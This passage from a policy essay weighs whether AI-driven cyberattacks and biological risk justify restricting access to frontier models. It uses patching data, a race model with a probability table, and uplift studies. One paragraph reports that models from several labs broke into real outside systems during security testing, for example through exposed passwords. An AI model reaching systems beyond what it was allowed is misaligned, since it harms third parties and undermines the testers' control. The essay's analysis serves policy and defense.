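His argument is compatible with Mosk's results because they concern different defenders. Microsoft can test a patch on its own machines before releasing it, but a hospital has to install it on computers that doctors are using. AI could therefore make software much better while hospitals continue to fall behind.

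Chismon expected AI-enabled attacks to grow. Alexander Martin observed in the same article that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in cyberattacks. This counts against the view that a surge in new flaws immediately leads to a surge in attacks. It is weaker evidence against Chismon, because he was describing a lasting disadvantage. VulnCheck's November figures also fit his prediction better than the September ones did.

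Individual incidents also show that the danger is real. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a criminal group with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Google believes the group developed the exploit with AI and planned to use it in a mass attack. It was the first such case Google had identified.

In November, VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, free software that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use for patient records. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five of them within 24 hours. VulnCheck's decoy systems in seven countries recorded more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days. The attacks show that some users have little time to install a patch. But attacks on decoys cannot show how many clinics lost data, and their speed alone does not show that the attackers used AI.

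Chismon does not say that attack is unstoppable. He recommends that organizations start with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarizing reports for human analysts, and keep improving their security in traditional ways. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026), a Google executive, is more optimistic about the long run. He expects a risky transition, after which AI will make code harder to exploit than ever. Google sells security products, so he has an interest in predicting both the risk and the improvement, but his forecast is consistent with the evidence so far.

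### Does restriction buy enough time?

Even a dangerous transition justifies restriction only if defenders can use the time. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a policy in which selected defenders get a model first and the public gets it later. The defenders benefit from this head start if they put their protection in place before attackers obtain a similar model and before the public release. If each side has a constant chance of finishing in any given month, the probability that the defenders win this race is

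d / (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a)w))

where d is 1 divided by the defenders' average time, a is 1 divided by the attackers' average time, and w is the length of the restriction. The table gives the results if attackers take 12 months on average.

| Defenders' average time | Six-month restriction | Twelve-month restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 32% | 43% |
| 6 months | 52% | 63% |
| 3 months | 73% | 79% |

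Suppose defenders take six months to make repairs and the restriction also lasts six months. Doubling the length of the restriction raises their chance from 52% to 63%, but halving their repair time raises it to 73%. In this example, helping defenders work faster is more useful than keeping the model from the public for longer.

Commey also asks whom a restriction delays. A foreign intelligence agency may be able to steal a model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model, but a volunteer who maintains open-source software usually cannot. If skilled attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, restriction can give the attackers an advantage. Restriction may still be worthwhile because it also keeps such models from less capable criminals who have no other way to get them.

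The evidence suggests that substitutes arrive within months. Mosk cites tests by AISI in which two leading Chinese open-weight models performed cyber tasks about as well as American models released four to seven months earlier. If the same delay applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, open-weight models would match it between August and November 2026. It could take longer, because Mythos was an unusually large advance. GLM-5.2, the newer of the two Chinese models, scored 21 in the summer on one US government test of writing exploits, against 57 for Mythos Preview. Among closed models, OpenAI was reporting a "critical" level of hacking ability by September.

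Mosk's results suggest that large software makers could use a head start of several months, but the open-source backlog and slow patching at ordinary organizations suggest that many other defenders could not. Extending the restriction would help those defenders only if attackers still had no substitute for the restricted model, and the spread of open-weight models makes that less likely every month. Experiments by Riegler and colleagues also suggest that attackers can get much of the same ability by building better tools around a weaker model, which would make restricting one model less effective.

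During the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real outside systems while the companies were testing the models' security skills. In most cases the models used simple methods, such as passwords that someone had left exposed. These accidents show that keeping a model inside a company does not by itself keep other people's computers safe, though they do not show that wider access would have been safer.

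### Why biology needs a separate test

This evidence about software doesn't show whether AI makes biological attack unstoppable. A company can send a software patch to millions of computers in a day and restore lost files from backups, but a vaccine takes months to develop, test and distribute. An infectious disease can also keep spreading after the attacker has stopped. A society might tolerate 20 hospital shutdowns a year, but a single epidemic could do more harm than any society could reasonably accept.

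A biological attack is also harder than a cyberattack because it requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and can fail at any of many physical steps. AI can advise on these steps more easily than it can carry them out. A hacker's AI agent can try 1,000 exploits in an afternoon and learn from each failure, while a laboratory experiment may take days or weeks.

Biological attacks are so rare that researchers cannot count them as they count exploited flaws. They rely on uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet or other ordinary sources. In a 2024 RAND study, teams planned a hypothetical biological attack, and the plans of teams with a chatbot were not significantly more workable than those of teams without one. Models were far weaker in 2024 than they are today, so the result is little evidence about the present danger. According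 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons.

Even a good uplift study can miss a dangerous effect. Suppose 1% of novices would succeed at a difficult task without AI and 3% would succeed with it. With 50 people in each group, researchers should expect an average of 0.5 successes without AI and 1.5 with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. If thousands of people tried, the same effect would matter a great deal. A positive result can also overstate the danger, because doing better on a safe laboratory exercise is not the same as making a weapon.

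Defense against biological attack depends mostly on measures outside the AI model. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. Health agencies can test wastewater for signs of an outbreak. Governments can stockpile good masks, improve ventilation in public buildings and prepare factories to make vaccines quickly. Several of these measures also work against natural epidemics, so they are worth having even if the danger from AI turns out to be small.

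In one respect, the case for restricting access is stronger in biology than in computing. Defenders of software need much the same skills as attackers, because both have to find the flaw. Most doctors, vaccine makers and health officials do not need instructions for making a disease more dangerous, so a model that refuses to provide them hinders defenders less. But this supports only narrow limits on certain kinds of help, with exceptions for qualified researchers. Any developer could apply such limits, so they do not require a few companies or agencies to control AI as a whole.
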